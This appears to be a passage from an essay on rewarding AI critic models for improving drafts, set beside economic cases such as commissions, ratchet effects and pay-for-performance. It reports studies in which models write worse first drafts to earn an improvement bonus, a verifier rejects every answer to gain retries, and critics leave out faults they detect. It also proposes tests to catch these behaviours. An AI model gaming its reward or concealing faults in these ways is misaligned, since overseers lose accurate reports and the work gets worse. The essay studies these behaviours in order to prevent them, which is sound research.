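Grossman and Milgrom argue that an overseer can infer from an adviser's silence that a draft is poor. Suppose an adviser wants the overseer to think well of a draft, and can either prove how sound it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, or say nothing. If the overseer rates every unproved draft at the average of 0.5, advisers with drafts above 0.5 will supply proof. The remaining unproved drafts average only 0.25, and once the overseer lowers its rating to match, advisers with drafts above 0.25 will supply proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues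 until only the adviser with the worst possible draft has nothing to gain by speaking.

People don't follow the argument to its conclusion. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, advisers disclosed favourable information but withheld much of the less favourable information. Many listeners weren't sceptical enough about what advisers had withheld, so the advisers benefited from withholding it.

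Unravelling is also incomplete if the adviser may have nothing to report. If there is an even chance that the adviser doesn't know how sound the draft is, an informed adviser can stay silent about the worst 41% of drafts and pass as uninformed. If advisers are informed 90% of the time, they can still hide the worst 24%. Critics like CTRL's often miss faults, so an overseer has little reason to read silence as concealment.

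A more basic obstacle is that a trained critic's improvement reward doesn't depend on the overseer's opinion. In the economic argument, the adviser speaks because the overseer's suspicion hurts the adviser. Suspicion gives the trained critic no such reason to disclose. The developer would have to build it into the reward, for example by listing the task's requirements and counting each one as violated unless the critic either reports a relevant fault or demonstrates that the draft meets the requirement.

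It is often hard to show that a critic has left out no faults, because no single input can prove that a program has no faults beyond those reported. A single failing input does prove that a program has a fault, so the reward for valid failing inputs in *Beyond the Verdict* protects against invented faults much better than against omitted ones.

### Faults that models detect but don't state

A critic may leave out a fault because it never noticed it, because it noticed something wrong but couldn't say what, or because training taught it that mentioning the fault earns less reward. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI looked for flaws that language models knew about but didn't state. They trained models by imitation to write answers, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and describe a flaw. Because the same model learned all three tasks, whatever it knew about a flaw when judging should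 also have been available when it wrote critiques.

They then had the model write two answers to a question and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person (or a program, for artificial tasks) checked whether the critique was valid, and they chose the answer without a valid, serious criticism. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques do, the model has information that it leaves out of its critiques.

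The results depended on the task:

- **Summaries of one aspect of a text:** the estimates picked better answers, and the gap was about the same for small and large models.
- **3-SAT, a logic puzzle:** the estimates also did better. The model had to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause held, and a critique had to name a clause that failed.
- **Six-digit addition and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions:** the critiques did better.

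Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't articulate. But a positive gap doesn't always mean that the model identified a specific fault. In the summaries, it might have recognised an author's style and guessed that this author tended to make mistakes. The gap can also be negative for an incidental reason, because the critique is checked externally and the private estimate isn't.

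These models had no incentive to hide anything, because they learned by imitating human critiques and received no reward for revisions. The gap therefore suggests that a critic may leave out problems it has detected even before it is rewarded for improvement. A developer who found such omissions after reinforcement learning would need to have measured them beforehand to attribute them to the reward.

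The gap between accurate verdicts and useful advice in the early training of RefCritic and Critique-RL may be related. But those experiments measured the quality of the revisions, so they don't show whether the critics missed the faults or found them and described them badly.

*Critique-RL* also ran its two stages twice in a row, adding a reward for revisions in the second stage each time. This offers a limited check on whether such a reward makes a critic leave more out.

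| Training so far | Detection accuracy on MATH (%) | Accuracy after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, verdict reward | 78.7 | 45.9 |
| Round 1, revision reward added | 82.8 | 48.6 |
| Round 2, verdict reward | 85.0 | 49.5 |
| Round 2, revision reward added | 86.5 | 51.0 |

The critic's verdicts improved both times after the revision reward was added, so the reward didn't teach it to pass off faulty drafts as sound. But the critic was still rewarded for correct verdicts, which discouraged concealment, and a verdict on the whole solution doesn't show whether the critique mentioned every fault.

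None of the experiments on CTRL, *Critique-RL*, RefCritic, RCO, TAISCORE and ECHO has shown a critic deliberately withholding a fault it had detected because silence brought more reward, and none was designed to detect this. When a critic approves a wrong draft, detection accuracy falls by the same amount whether the critic missed the fault or suppressed it. The overcautious critics in *Critique-RL*'s preliminary runs approved too many wrong drafts, but a failure to learn is enough to explain that.

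A developer could test whether a critic has lost skill or learned to leave faults out by planting known faults in drafts. Some should be faults that earn the critic no reward, because the reviser can't repair them or the grader can't detect them. The developer would then measure, before and after reinforcement learning, how often the critique mentions a fault and how often the critic recognises it when asked about it directly. If both rates fell, the critic would probably have lost skill. If recognition held steady while mentions of the unrewarded faults fell, the reward would have taught the critic to leave them out, whether or not it had anything like an intention to conceal them.

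## Can the critic gain by saving problems for later or keeping drafts poor?

A critic that comments over several rounds can't gain by saving a problem for later if its reward is the plain sum of the improvements, because that sum depends only on the first and last scores. However, small changes to the reward can make saving problems worthwhile. In published experiments, models that wrote their own first drafts learned to write worse ones when the reward favoured a second attempt that was better than the first. There is much less evidence that critics, which affect drafts only through their feedback, learn to keep drafts poor.

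### Two faults and two rounds

Let $y_t$ be the revision after round $t$. When all rounds count equally, the improvements over $T$ rounds add up to $S(y_T) - S(y_0)$ because the intermediate scores cancel in a telescoping sum.

In this example, a critic has two rounds to review a draft that scores 0.6 because it has two faults worth 0.2 each. The critic can report both faults at once or one per round. It can also recommend a harmful change that lowers the score by another 0.2, then have everything repaired in the second round. The table shows the critic's total reward for each option under the plain sum and three variations.

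| Critic's advice | Scores | Sum of improvements | Bonus of 0.1 per improved round | Losses count as zero | Second round counts 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults at once | 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| One fault per round | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Damage, then repair | 0.6, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.34 |

A critic that gets a fixed bonus for each improved round can increase its total reward by splitting its advice across rounds. The win-rate rewards described earlier have the same effect if a developer adds them up over rounds. With 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, a critic that reports both faults in the first of two rounds gets 1.5 (a win, then a tie), while a critic that reports one fault per round gets 2.

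If drops in score count as zero, the critic earns reward by repairing damage it caused earlier, and with more rounds it could do this repeatedly. Counting only gains above the best earlier score, as investment funds do with a "high-water mark", would remove this reward.

Discounting the second round gives the critic a reason to report everything early. A developer may want that, since every round takes time and computing power. Uncertainty about whether there will be another round has the same effect. If the loop has a 10% chance of stopping after the first round, a critic that saves one fault earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 on average.

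The critic should sometimes split its advice across rounds. If the reviser fails when it attempts two repairs at once but can make them one at a time, splitting the advice leads to a better final revision, and the plain sum rewards the critic for that.

These totals assume that training credits the first critique with the rewards of both rounds. If each critique earns only the improvement in its own round, the critic never gains by saving a fault for later, even with the bonus. The first critique then earns 0.5 for reporting both faults and 0.3 for reporting one, whatever happens in the second round. But the critic also has no reason to recommend a restructuring that improves the draft only a round later.

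### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language models. When an agent seldom reaches its goal, they often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward on every approach. This is the damage-then-repair strategy from the table.

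Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an extra reward leaves an agent's best policy unchanged if it equals the change in potential at each step, where the potential is a number assigned to each state. A cyclist rewarded this way gains nothing by riding in a loop, because riding away from the goal subtracts as much reward as riding back adds. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack this form.

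For a critic, the state is the current draft and the potential is that draft's score. A developer can therefore add each round's improvement to a reward for final quality without changing which advice is best. Li and colleagues' logarithmic reward is also a difference in potential, so their critic couldn't get more reward by spreading a repair over several stages.

If later rewards count less by a factor $\gamma$ per round, the safe form is

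$$\gamma S(y_t) - S(y_{t-1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, all three courses in the table earn 0.21. This correction removes the incentive to report faults early, so a developer who wants early reports should leave it out.

The guarantee also requires that each text has a score. A judge that only compares pairs of texts may not have consistent preferences. Suppose it prefers a concise version to a detailed one, a friendly version to the concise one, and the detailed version to the friendly one. A critic that steered the reviser around this loop would earn a reward each round, even though the text would return to the detailed version it started from.

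### Models that write their own baseline

The incentive to start badly is strongest when one model writes both the draft and the revision and is rewarded for the difference in quality. Developers might add such a reward to make the model revise, because a model rewarded only for its second attempt often learns to write the best first attempt it can and then repeat it.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports a severe case of this problem. The model receives a picture of a chart, writes a program to redraw it, views the result, and writes a second version of the program. The experiments compared a reward based on the second version alone with two rewards that added a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second version scored higher than the first. One of these two also gave the first version's score half weight. The scores, on a 100-point scale, measure how well the chart's type, layout, text and colours match the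 original.

| Reward | First programs that ran (%) | First score | Second score | Charts improved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score | 91.8 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 |
| Second score and bonus | 64.5 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 |
| Second score, bonus and half the first score | 96.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2 |

With the bonus alone, the model improved nearly nine in ten charts, but almost entirely by making the first version worse. The final charts were hardly better than those made without the bonus.

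Adding half the first score stopped this, although it didn't remove the incentive completely. Lowering the first reward by 0.05 would lose the model 0.025 and could still earn it the bonus of 0.1. The model didn't learn this strategy in training. It went back to repeating its first program, which it did in 55.6% of cases.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, describe the same failure in small models that write and then correct programs. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of tests that the two attempts pass, the reward is

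$$(r_2 - r_1) + \gamma r_1 = r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the reward is just the improvement between attempts, and training often lowered the first score to widen the gap. With $\gamma = 1$, only the second attempt counts, and the model did not learn to correct itself. Cho and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.5$. On a set of simple programming exercises, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 45.0% at the first attempt and 54.2% at the second, up from 9.0% and 10.2% before training.

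First attempts probably improved so much, even though the chosen reward still subtracts half of the first score, because a second attempt builds on the first. If raising the first score by one point raises the second by $k$ points on average, a better first attempt increases the reward whenever $k > 1 - \gamma$. The second score therefore has to rise by more than half a point with $\gamma = 0.5$, but by more than a full point with $\gamma = 0$, which seldom happens when a good first answer leaves less to improve.

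A much larger bonus did no such harm when only the second attempt received it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe, which gives the second attempt a bonus of ten times the improvement and the first attempt only its own score. Training with SCoRe raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 52.6% to 60.0% for first attempts and from 41.4% to 64.4% for second attempts. Without the bonus, first attempts were just as accurate, but second attempts reached only 62.6%.

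The algebra shows why it matters which attempt receives the credit. Let $\alpha$ be the size of the bonus, and suppose training passes a share $\gamma$ of the second attempt's reward back to the first. The first attempt then earns

$$r_1 + \gamma\left[r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\right]$$

so the total weight on $r_1$ is $1 - \gamma\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, the weight turns negative as soon as $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1. Kumar and colleagues did try passing credit back with $\gamma = 0.8$, but with $\alpha$ reduced to 1, which leaves a positive weight of 0.2. The model then rarely changed its answers, which is the failure the bonus was meant to prevent.

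The accuracy of SCoRe's first attempts did fall slightly on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 53.7% to 52.4%. That is a difference of about two of the benchmark's 164 problems, so chance could easily explain it. Second attempts improved from 56.7% to 64.6%.

*MM-ReCoder* tested a different way of protecting the first attempt. The model wrote one first version of each chart and eight corrections of it, and training adjusted only how it wrote corrections. All eight corrections therefore had the same baseline, as critiques of a single draft do. After this phase, the model improved 14.4% of charts. A second phase of training rewarded both versions according to the second version's score. This raised their average scores to 83.7 and 86.0, the best final result of the strategies tested.

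### A verifier that rejected everything

*PAG* (2025) describes the closest case to a critic that prolongs its own work. One model solves a mathematics problem and then judges its own solution. If it judges the solution wrong, it tries again; otherwise the process ends. Each correct solution and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1.

When training passed rewards from later turns back to earlier ones, the verifier collapsed into calling every answer wrong. This could happen because a false rejection loses little reward. Rejecting a correct solution forfeits 1 for the verdict, but it allows another attempt, which can earn 1 if it is also correct. Rejecting a wrong solution earns the reward for the verdict and allows a retry that may succeed.

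The underlying mistake is to add up the scores of all attempts, because that sum grows with the number of rounds. If improvements had been added up instead, a second correct solution would have earned nothing. *PAG* solved the problem by crediting each turn only with its own reward. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 91.2% of its correct answers and 65.8% of its wrong ones.

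A critic that can end the loop could learn the same habit if its reward rose with every extra round. CTRL's critic had no such incentive, because it trained on single rounds.

### When feedback changes the next draft

A critic that never writes a draft may still influence its baseline if the reviser keeps learning. Feedback that teaches the reviser to avoid a fault leaves less for the critic to improve next time.

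*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Bi-NAC to train a critic and a reviser together. The reviser writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the reviser tries again. Both models earn 1 if the revision is correct and 0 otherwise. Training uses the reviser's reward to reinforce both the draft and the revision, so a wrong draft that leads to a correct revision earns as much as a correct draft that stays correct.

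The method is "bilevel" because it nests the reviser's learning problem inside the critic's. Ideally, the critic would choose the feedback that works best once the reviser has adapted to it. Training approximates this by comparing the current reviser with a recent saved version that stands in for the fully adapted one. If this comparison has weight $\lambda$, a critique gets credit of $1+\lambda$ for success with the current reviser and loses $\lambda$ for success with the saved version. Feedback that works equally well with both still gets a net credit of 1.

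The table shows results for 1-billion-parameter Llama models on 500 MATH problems. Draft accuracy is calculated as the final accuracy minus the reported gain.

| Models trained | Correct drafts (%) | Correct revisions (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.8 | 35.4 | 9.6 |
| Critic only | 29.2 | 38.0 | 8.8 |
| Reviser only, with generic feedback | 32.2 | 39.6 | 7.4 |
| Both, without the bilevel comparison | 32.2 | 41.8 | 9.6 |
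| Both, with the bilevel comparison | 35.2 | 46.6 | 11.4 |

Joint training improved the drafts by more than nine points, even though the reward didn't require a draft to be correct. A correct draft is probably the easiest way to get a correct revision. Part of the rise may also come from the training schedule, which devoted some iterations to first attempts.

A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no critic, answered 36.6% correctly, slightly more than Bi-NAC's drafts. That small gap isn't evidence that Bi-NAC held its drafts back, because scores also differed between drafts that should have been equally accurate. The reviser in the "critic only" row was untrained, so its drafts should have been as accurate as those in the first row, but they scored 3.4 points higher.

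The table also shows why the gain from draft to revision is a poor measure of progress when the accuracy of the drafts can change. Training only the reviser made the revisions 4.2 points more accurate, but it reduced the gain by 2.2 points because the drafts improved even more. A developer who judged by the gain would therefore prefer the untrained pair to the pair with the trained reviser.

Singh and colleagues rewarded final answers, so their results don't show what an improvement reward would do in this setting. If the reviser's drafts also earned the improvement reward, the reviser would have the same incentive to write poor first drafts as the model in *MM-ReCoder*.

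Whether the critic can gain this way depends on how far into the future its training counts rewards. Suppose that after joint training with one critic, 35% of the reviser's drafts and 47% of its revisions are correct, while with another critic 25% of drafts and 45% of revisions are correct. The first critic is better, but an improvement reward measured at that point would be higher for the second, at 20 percentage points compared with 12. A critic trained to maximise this reward would have an incentive to keep the reviser dependent on its help.

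Bi-NAC's actual update would not give the critic this incentive, because it treats the adapted reviser as fixed when it calculates how to change the critic. The reviser's drafts are then fixed too, so their scores cancel as they do for a single draft. GRPO would not create the incentive either when it compares several critiques of one draft, because none of them gets credit for what the reviser learns later.

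The incentive would return if the reward covered a longer sequence. Suppose a critic helps a reviser with ten programs, the reviser remembers its advice, and every draft would contain the same mistake unless the critic had already explained it. Fixing the mistake raises a program's score by 0.3. A critic that explains the general mistake on the first program earns 0.3 there and nothing afterwards, while one that only patches each program earns 0.3 ten times. The final programs are equally good, so both critics would earn the same if the reward were for final quality. A developer would create the same incentive, without changing the training algorithm, by keeping whichever of several critics had caused the most total improvement.

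A critic can bring further gains in later rounds without having saved problems for them. With Qwen3-1.7B, Bi-NAC's first critique raised accuracy from 62.4% to 70.2%, the second raised it to 71.6%, and further critiques didn't help. CTRL's critic also brought further gains over three rounds. Both critics had trained with one critique per draft, so they had never been rewarded for holding a fault back. A developer could test for saving by planting two independent faults in each draft and training one critic on the plain sum of gains across rounds and another with a bonus per round. If the bonus taught the second critic to save faults, it would mention fewer than the first critic in the opening round but find as many when asked for a complete list.

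### Targets that rise after a good year

People do remember that a good result this year will raise next year's target, so workers or managers hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A classic example is the Soviet factory manager who avoided exceeding the plan by much because planners would build the extra output into the next plan.

Suppose a worker earns a bonus of $1 for every unit produced above the previous year's output. An extra unit this year earns $1 but raises next year's target, which reduces next year's bonus by $1. If the worker values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the extra unit is worth 10 cents. In the last year before retirement, it is worth the full dollar because the worker won't face the higher target.

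Over a career, the worker's bonuses telescope just as the critic's rewards do, adding up to the last year's output minus the starting level. This is a serious flaw for a factory, where every year's output has value, but it is harmless for successive versions of one essay, because only the last version matters.

Schools face a similar problem when governments judge them on their pupils' gains. *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2016) studied a scheme in North Carolina that set targets from pupils' earlier scores and paid teachers bonuses of up to $1,500. A school that raises its fifth-graders' scores faces a higher target for them in sixth grade, but a school that ends at fifth grade has no such target to worry about. Macartney compared schools that teach different grades and found clear evidence of ratchet effects, with schools distorting their effort less when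 they had less time left with their pupils.

Besides holding back, a party rewarded for fixing a problem can keep its baseline favourable by creating more of the problem. Chemical plants that earned money by destroying the waste gas HFC-23 could also produce more of it. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, destroying a tonne of it counted as much as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even at €1 per credit, each tonne would have brought in €11,700, and destroying the gas could cost far less than the credits were worth.

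*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined the Russian plants that earned credits for destroying the greenhouse gases HFC-23 and SF6. Once extra waste gas could earn credits, every project increased its waste gas production to unprecedented levels. The plants earned credits for cleaning up waste they would not otherwise have produced, much as the model in *MM-ReCoder* earned a bonus for repairing charts it would otherwise have drawn well.

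Regulators can prevent this by fixing the baseline at its level before the payments began. A developer could likewise compare each revision with a draft written by a frozen copy of the original reviser. The critic couldn't influence that draft, so it would have the same incentives as if it were rewarded only for the quality of the final revision, and that simpler reward doesn't require a frozen copy.

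## What happened when financial and medical advisers were paid by results?

Like a critic, financial advisers and doctors examine a case, look for what is wrong and recommend a change. Linking their pay to results has sometimes improved those results, but it has also led advisers to push the products that pay them best, surgeons to operate on healthier patients, and insurers to report more illness.

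### Paying for a sale

An adviser on commission is paid for one result, the customer's purchase. The company behind the product pays the commission, so the advice can look free. *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) cites a survey of about six thousand recent buyers of financial products in Europe. More than half believed the advice they got was completely independent, and only about 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker had paid a direct fee for it.

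Their model has a customer choosing between a basic product and a premium one. The adviser privately estimates the probability $q$ that the premium product suits this customer better. Selling it brings a commission $t$. If the customer ends up with the wrong product, the adviser loses $\rho$, perhaps through a fine or lost business. The adviser therefore recommends the premium product when

$$q > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2\rho}$$

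With $\rho = 100$ and no commission, the cut-off is 0.5 and the advice is unbiased. A commission of 60 lowers the cut-off to 0.2, and a commission of 100 or more makes the adviser recommend the premium product to everyone.

How much this hurts customers depends on whether they expect it. Suppose the right product is worth 100 more to a customer than the wrong one, and the adviser's estimate of the chance that the premium product is right is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.8. An honest adviser recommends the premium product only to customers with an estimate of 0.8, for whom it is worth 80 − 20 = 60 more than the basic one. They are a quarter of all customers, so honest advice is worth an average of 15 per customer. The table shows what the adviser and the product's provider do to maximize their combined earnings. Prices are shown as the amount above cost.

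| | Customers who expect bias | Customers who trust the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for advice | 15 | 0 |
| Price of the premium product | 0 | 60 |
| Commission | 0 | 60 |
| Share told to buy the premium product | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |
| Customer's average gain from advice | 0 | −45 |
| Joint profit, after extra penalties | 15 | 30 |

Wary customers know that a high price will fund a high commission, so the firms do best by keeping the price at cost and charging openly for good advice. Trusting customers think they have a one-in-four chance of buying something worth its price of 60, but three quarters of them buy it, and two thirds of those buyers would have been better off with the basic product even if both had cost the same.

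A ban on commissions protects trusting customers, but disclosure protects them only if it makes them wary. Competition reduces the bias by lowering prices. Inderst and Ottaviani find, however, that firms still earn more from trusting customers than from wary ones, and so have little reason to educate them.

Banning commissions can also make advice worse, because a commission may give the adviser a reason to investigate. Suppose the premium product suits 40% of customers, $\rho$ is still 100, and the adviser can investigate to find out for certain which product suits. With no commission, an adviser who doesn't investigate recommends the basic product and is wrong 40% of the time, so investigating is worth 40 to the adviser. With a commission of 20, an adviser who hasn't investigated has no preference between the two products, and investigating is worth 48. With a commission of 60, it is worth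 only 24, because the adviser would be willing to sell the premium product without investigating. If investigating costs 45, the adviser does it only if the commission is between 12.5 and 25.

A developer could use the same device on a critic that has little reason to check drafts, such as one rewarded for correct verdicts when 92% of the drafts are wrong. A bonus of 0.84 for every approval would make the critic indifferent between approving and rejecting everything, and would raise what it gains by checking perfectly from 0.08 to about 0.15. But if its checks were imperfect, the critic would gain by approving any draft with more than an 8% chance of being correct. The balanced mix of drafts suggested earlier does not have this drawback.

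### When the adviser also has to find the customer

Many advisers are salespeople who must find customers before they can advise them. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Misselling through Agents*, study how a firm should pay such an agent. The agent earns a salary $w$ if there is no sale, $w + b$ if there is a sale and nobody complains, and nothing if the customer complains. If a share $\psi$ of unsuitable sales leads to a complaint, the agent recommends the product when

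$$\bigl[1 - \psi(1-q)\bigr](w + b) \ge w$$

Suppose half of all unsuitable sales lead to a complaint and the salary is 100. With a commission of 25, the agent sells only if the product has at least a 60% chance of suiting the customer. If customers become harder to find and the firm raises the commission to 100 to keep the agent searching, the agent gains by selling to everyone.

The firm could restore the old standard by raising the salary too, but that is expensive because it has to pay the salary even when no sale takes place. It can't tell whether the agent found a customer and honestly advised against buying, or never searched at all. Inderst and Ottaviani show that a firm therefore tolerates some unsuitable sales on which it expects to lose money. Separating the search for customers from the advice can reduce the problem. They also note that financial institutions reportedly paid £12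 billion in compensation for mis-selling after a review of British private pension sales in 1994.

A critic's approval is similarly ambiguous, since the critic may have checked the draft carefully or not at all. But the developer can score the draft to find out whether the approval was right, which the selling firm can't do with a customer who went home without buying.

### Undercover clients and commission bans

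Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, had trained auditors take different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios contained mistakes that an adviser could profit from, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others, such as a portfolio of cheap index funds that track the market, ran against the adviser's interests. The advisers encouraged clients to chase past returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

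The advisers thus treated a sound portfolio as if it needed fixing, somewhat as a critic model does when it raises a false alarm about a correct draft. But the study varied the clients and not the advisers' pay, so it can't separate the effect of commissions from that of a sincere belief in active management. Changes in the rules on pay give more direct evidence of the effect of pay.

Britain banned commissions on retail investment products from the end of 2012. *Early indications that reforms of financial advice are working*, a statement by the FCA, the British financial regulator, reports a marked fall in sales of the products that had paid the highest commissions. COVER's *RDR is working, FCA declares* reports that sales of products that had paid little or no commission rose. Professional Adviser's *Advisers charging post RDR despite lower product prices* reports that product prices fell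 by at least the amount of the old commissions, but customers did not keep all of the savings because advisers charged them more. The feared shortage of advice did not appear on any large scale, and International Adviser reports that advisers could still take on more clients. All these findings come from a review that the regulator commissioned of its own reform.

The Netherlands also banned commissions on some products. Oxera's *Improving consumer engagement with financial services* says the Dutch measures removed problematic complex products and stopped customers from being steered towards them. But the ban came with other reforms, and the Dutch finance minister told parliament that nobody could separate their effects.

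In 2013, the Israeli government cut commissions by different amounts for different types of fund, which allows a cleaner comparison. Sokolinski (2022), in *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice*, found that the reform greatly reduced funds' expenses and that more money then flowed into them. Funds with price-sensitive investors received 35% larger inflows. These figures measure prices and investment, not the quality of the advice.

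A legal duty to clients can improve what advisers sell even when they still earn commissions. Some US states require broker-dealers, who sell investments, to act in the client's interest, which is called a fiduciary duty. Broker-dealers in those states sell fewer variable annuities, a type of retirement product, and the ones they sell tend to have lower fees and higher returns.

These results support the prediction that advisers recommend the products that pay them more, but they don't settle whether a complete ban on commissions is best. In Inderst and Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), rival companies pay the same adviser, and the company with the lowest costs can afford the largest commission. Commissions then steer customers towards products that are cheaper to supply, and capping or disclosing them can weaken this useful effect.

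### Sharing the gains but not the losses

A commission depends on whether the client follows the advice, so it resembles a reward for the share of comments that programmers act on. A performance fee is closer to the improvement reward, since it depends on how well the client's money does. Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people, have traditionally kept about 20% of the gains but don't refund 20% of the losses.

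A one-sided fee of this kind can make a bad gamble profitable for the manager. Suppose a fund holds $100 million and pays its manager a basic fee of $1 million plus 10% of any amount by which the fund beats a market index. Under a symmetric fee, the manager would also lose 10% of any shortfall. The manager can choose careful research, which will beat the index by $2 million, or a gamble that is equally likely to finish $10 million ahead or $10 million behind.

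| | Careful research | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average result against the index | +2.0 | 0 |
| Manager's average pay, gains-only fee | 1.2 | **1.5** |
| Manager's average pay, symmetric fee | **1.2** | 1.0 |
| Clients' average result after a gains-only fee | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| Clients' average result after a symmetric fee | +0.8 | −1.0 |

The gains-only fee pays the manager $2 million if the gamble succeeds and $1 million if it fails, an average of $1.5 million. The symmetric fee pays $2 million or nothing, an average of $1 million, so the manager prefers the research.

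US law lets mutual funds, which sell shares to the general public, charge a performance fee only if it is symmetric. The fee must fall as much for trailing an index as it would rise for beating it by the same margin. The industry calls this a fulcrum fee.

Few funds use fulcrum fees, which rise and fall symmetrically with performance, and these fees have not stopped managers from taking extra risk. *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2003) found that funds with fulcrum fees picked stocks well and had lower expenses, but took more risk than other funds and increased it after a period of poor performance. Investors' behavior may explain some of this risk-taking, because they put new money into the most successful funds and are slower to leave the worst ones. A fund's basic fee grows with the money it holds, so even with a symmetric performance fee, a manager can gain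 more from a lucky year than they lose from an unlucky one.

Hedge funds commonly limit their fees with a high-water mark, so the manager earns a share only of gains above the fund's highest previous value. If a fund falls from 100 to 80 and climbs back to 100, the manager earns nothing for the climb. Without the mark, a manager who charges 20% of gains would earn 4 for recovering money the manager had lost.

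The high-water mark doesn't make the manager share in the losses, and it can encourage desperate bets. If the fund is at 80, a safe investment that brings it to 84 earns no fee. A bet with an even chance of ending at 110 or 50 earns an average fee of 1, although it leaves the fund with 80 on average. A manager who expects to stay for many years has a reason to refuse the bet, since a fall to 50 would put the next fee much further off. Consistent with this, Aragon and Nanda (2012), in *Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds*, found that poorly performing funds were less inclined to raise their risk if they had a high-water mark and faced little immediate danger of closing.

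A critic has no such future to protect. If its reward counts losses as zero, a bad recommendation on one draft doesn't reduce what it can earn on the next. Suppose a draft scores 0.5, and the critic can recommend either a fix that is certain to raise the score to 0.6 or a rewrite that is equally likely to reach 0.9 or 0.1. The rewrite earns 0.2 on average and the fix earns 0.1. Under the plain improvement reward, which counts losses in full, the rewrite earns zero on average, so the critic does better with the fix.

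### Paying doctors for volume or for quality

Fee-for-service, the traditional way of paying doctors in much of the world, pays them for each visit, test or operation and doesn't require measuring whether the patient got better. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, measured how strongly doctors responded to a change in fees. In 1997 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, merged many of its payment regions, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others for reasons unrelated to local patients. On average, a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care. The response was strongest for elective procedures such as cataract surgery. The effects on health seemed small, though the estimates were imprecise.

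Health systems have tried to correct this by paying for quality, with mixed results. In north-west England, 24 hospitals competed for bonuses based on measures of good care. *Reduced Mortality with Hospital Pay for Performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths within 30 days of admission there and in the rest of the country. Over the first 18 months, the combined death rate for pneumonia, heart failure and heart attacks fell by 1.3 percentage points more in the north-west than elsewhere. A follow-up found that this advantage had not lasted.

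The American scheme on which the English one was based had no detectable effect on survival. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha, Joynt and colleagues, 2012) compared 252 hospitals that could earn bonuses with 3,363 that only had to publish their results. Death rates fell at almost the same pace in both groups over six years. England's larger bonuses may explain the early difference between the schemes, but so may the staff and training that the English hospitals added.

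In 2004, family doctors in Britain began to earn large bonuses for meeting quality targets. Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, found that care for asthma and diabetes then improved faster than before, while care for heart disease kept improving at its earlier rate. By 2007 progress had slowed for all three. Aspects of care that earned no bonus had worsened for patients with asthma or heart disease, as multitask theory predicts.

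### Choosing easier patients

Judging doctors by whether patients survive creates another problem, because some patients are much more likely to die than others. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients with a 2% risk of death and 50 with a 10% risk. On average, 7 of the 150 die, or 4.7%. The surgeon can report a death rate of 2% by turning away the high-risk patients, without becoming any better at surgery.

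New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. No payment depended on these report cards, but a surgeon could lose patients over a bad result. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, though a surgeon may know of risks the adjustment leaves out.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared older patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards were first published. They measured how ill patients had been by their hospital use in the year before. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, so the health of the whole group shows the report cards' overall effect.

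After publication, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. The number of operations rose, mostly because more of the healthier patients had one. One benefit was that patients with more serious conditions became more likely to go to the hospitals best equipped for them. But heart attack patients who were already very ill had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm on balance, at least in the short run.

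### Recording sicker patients

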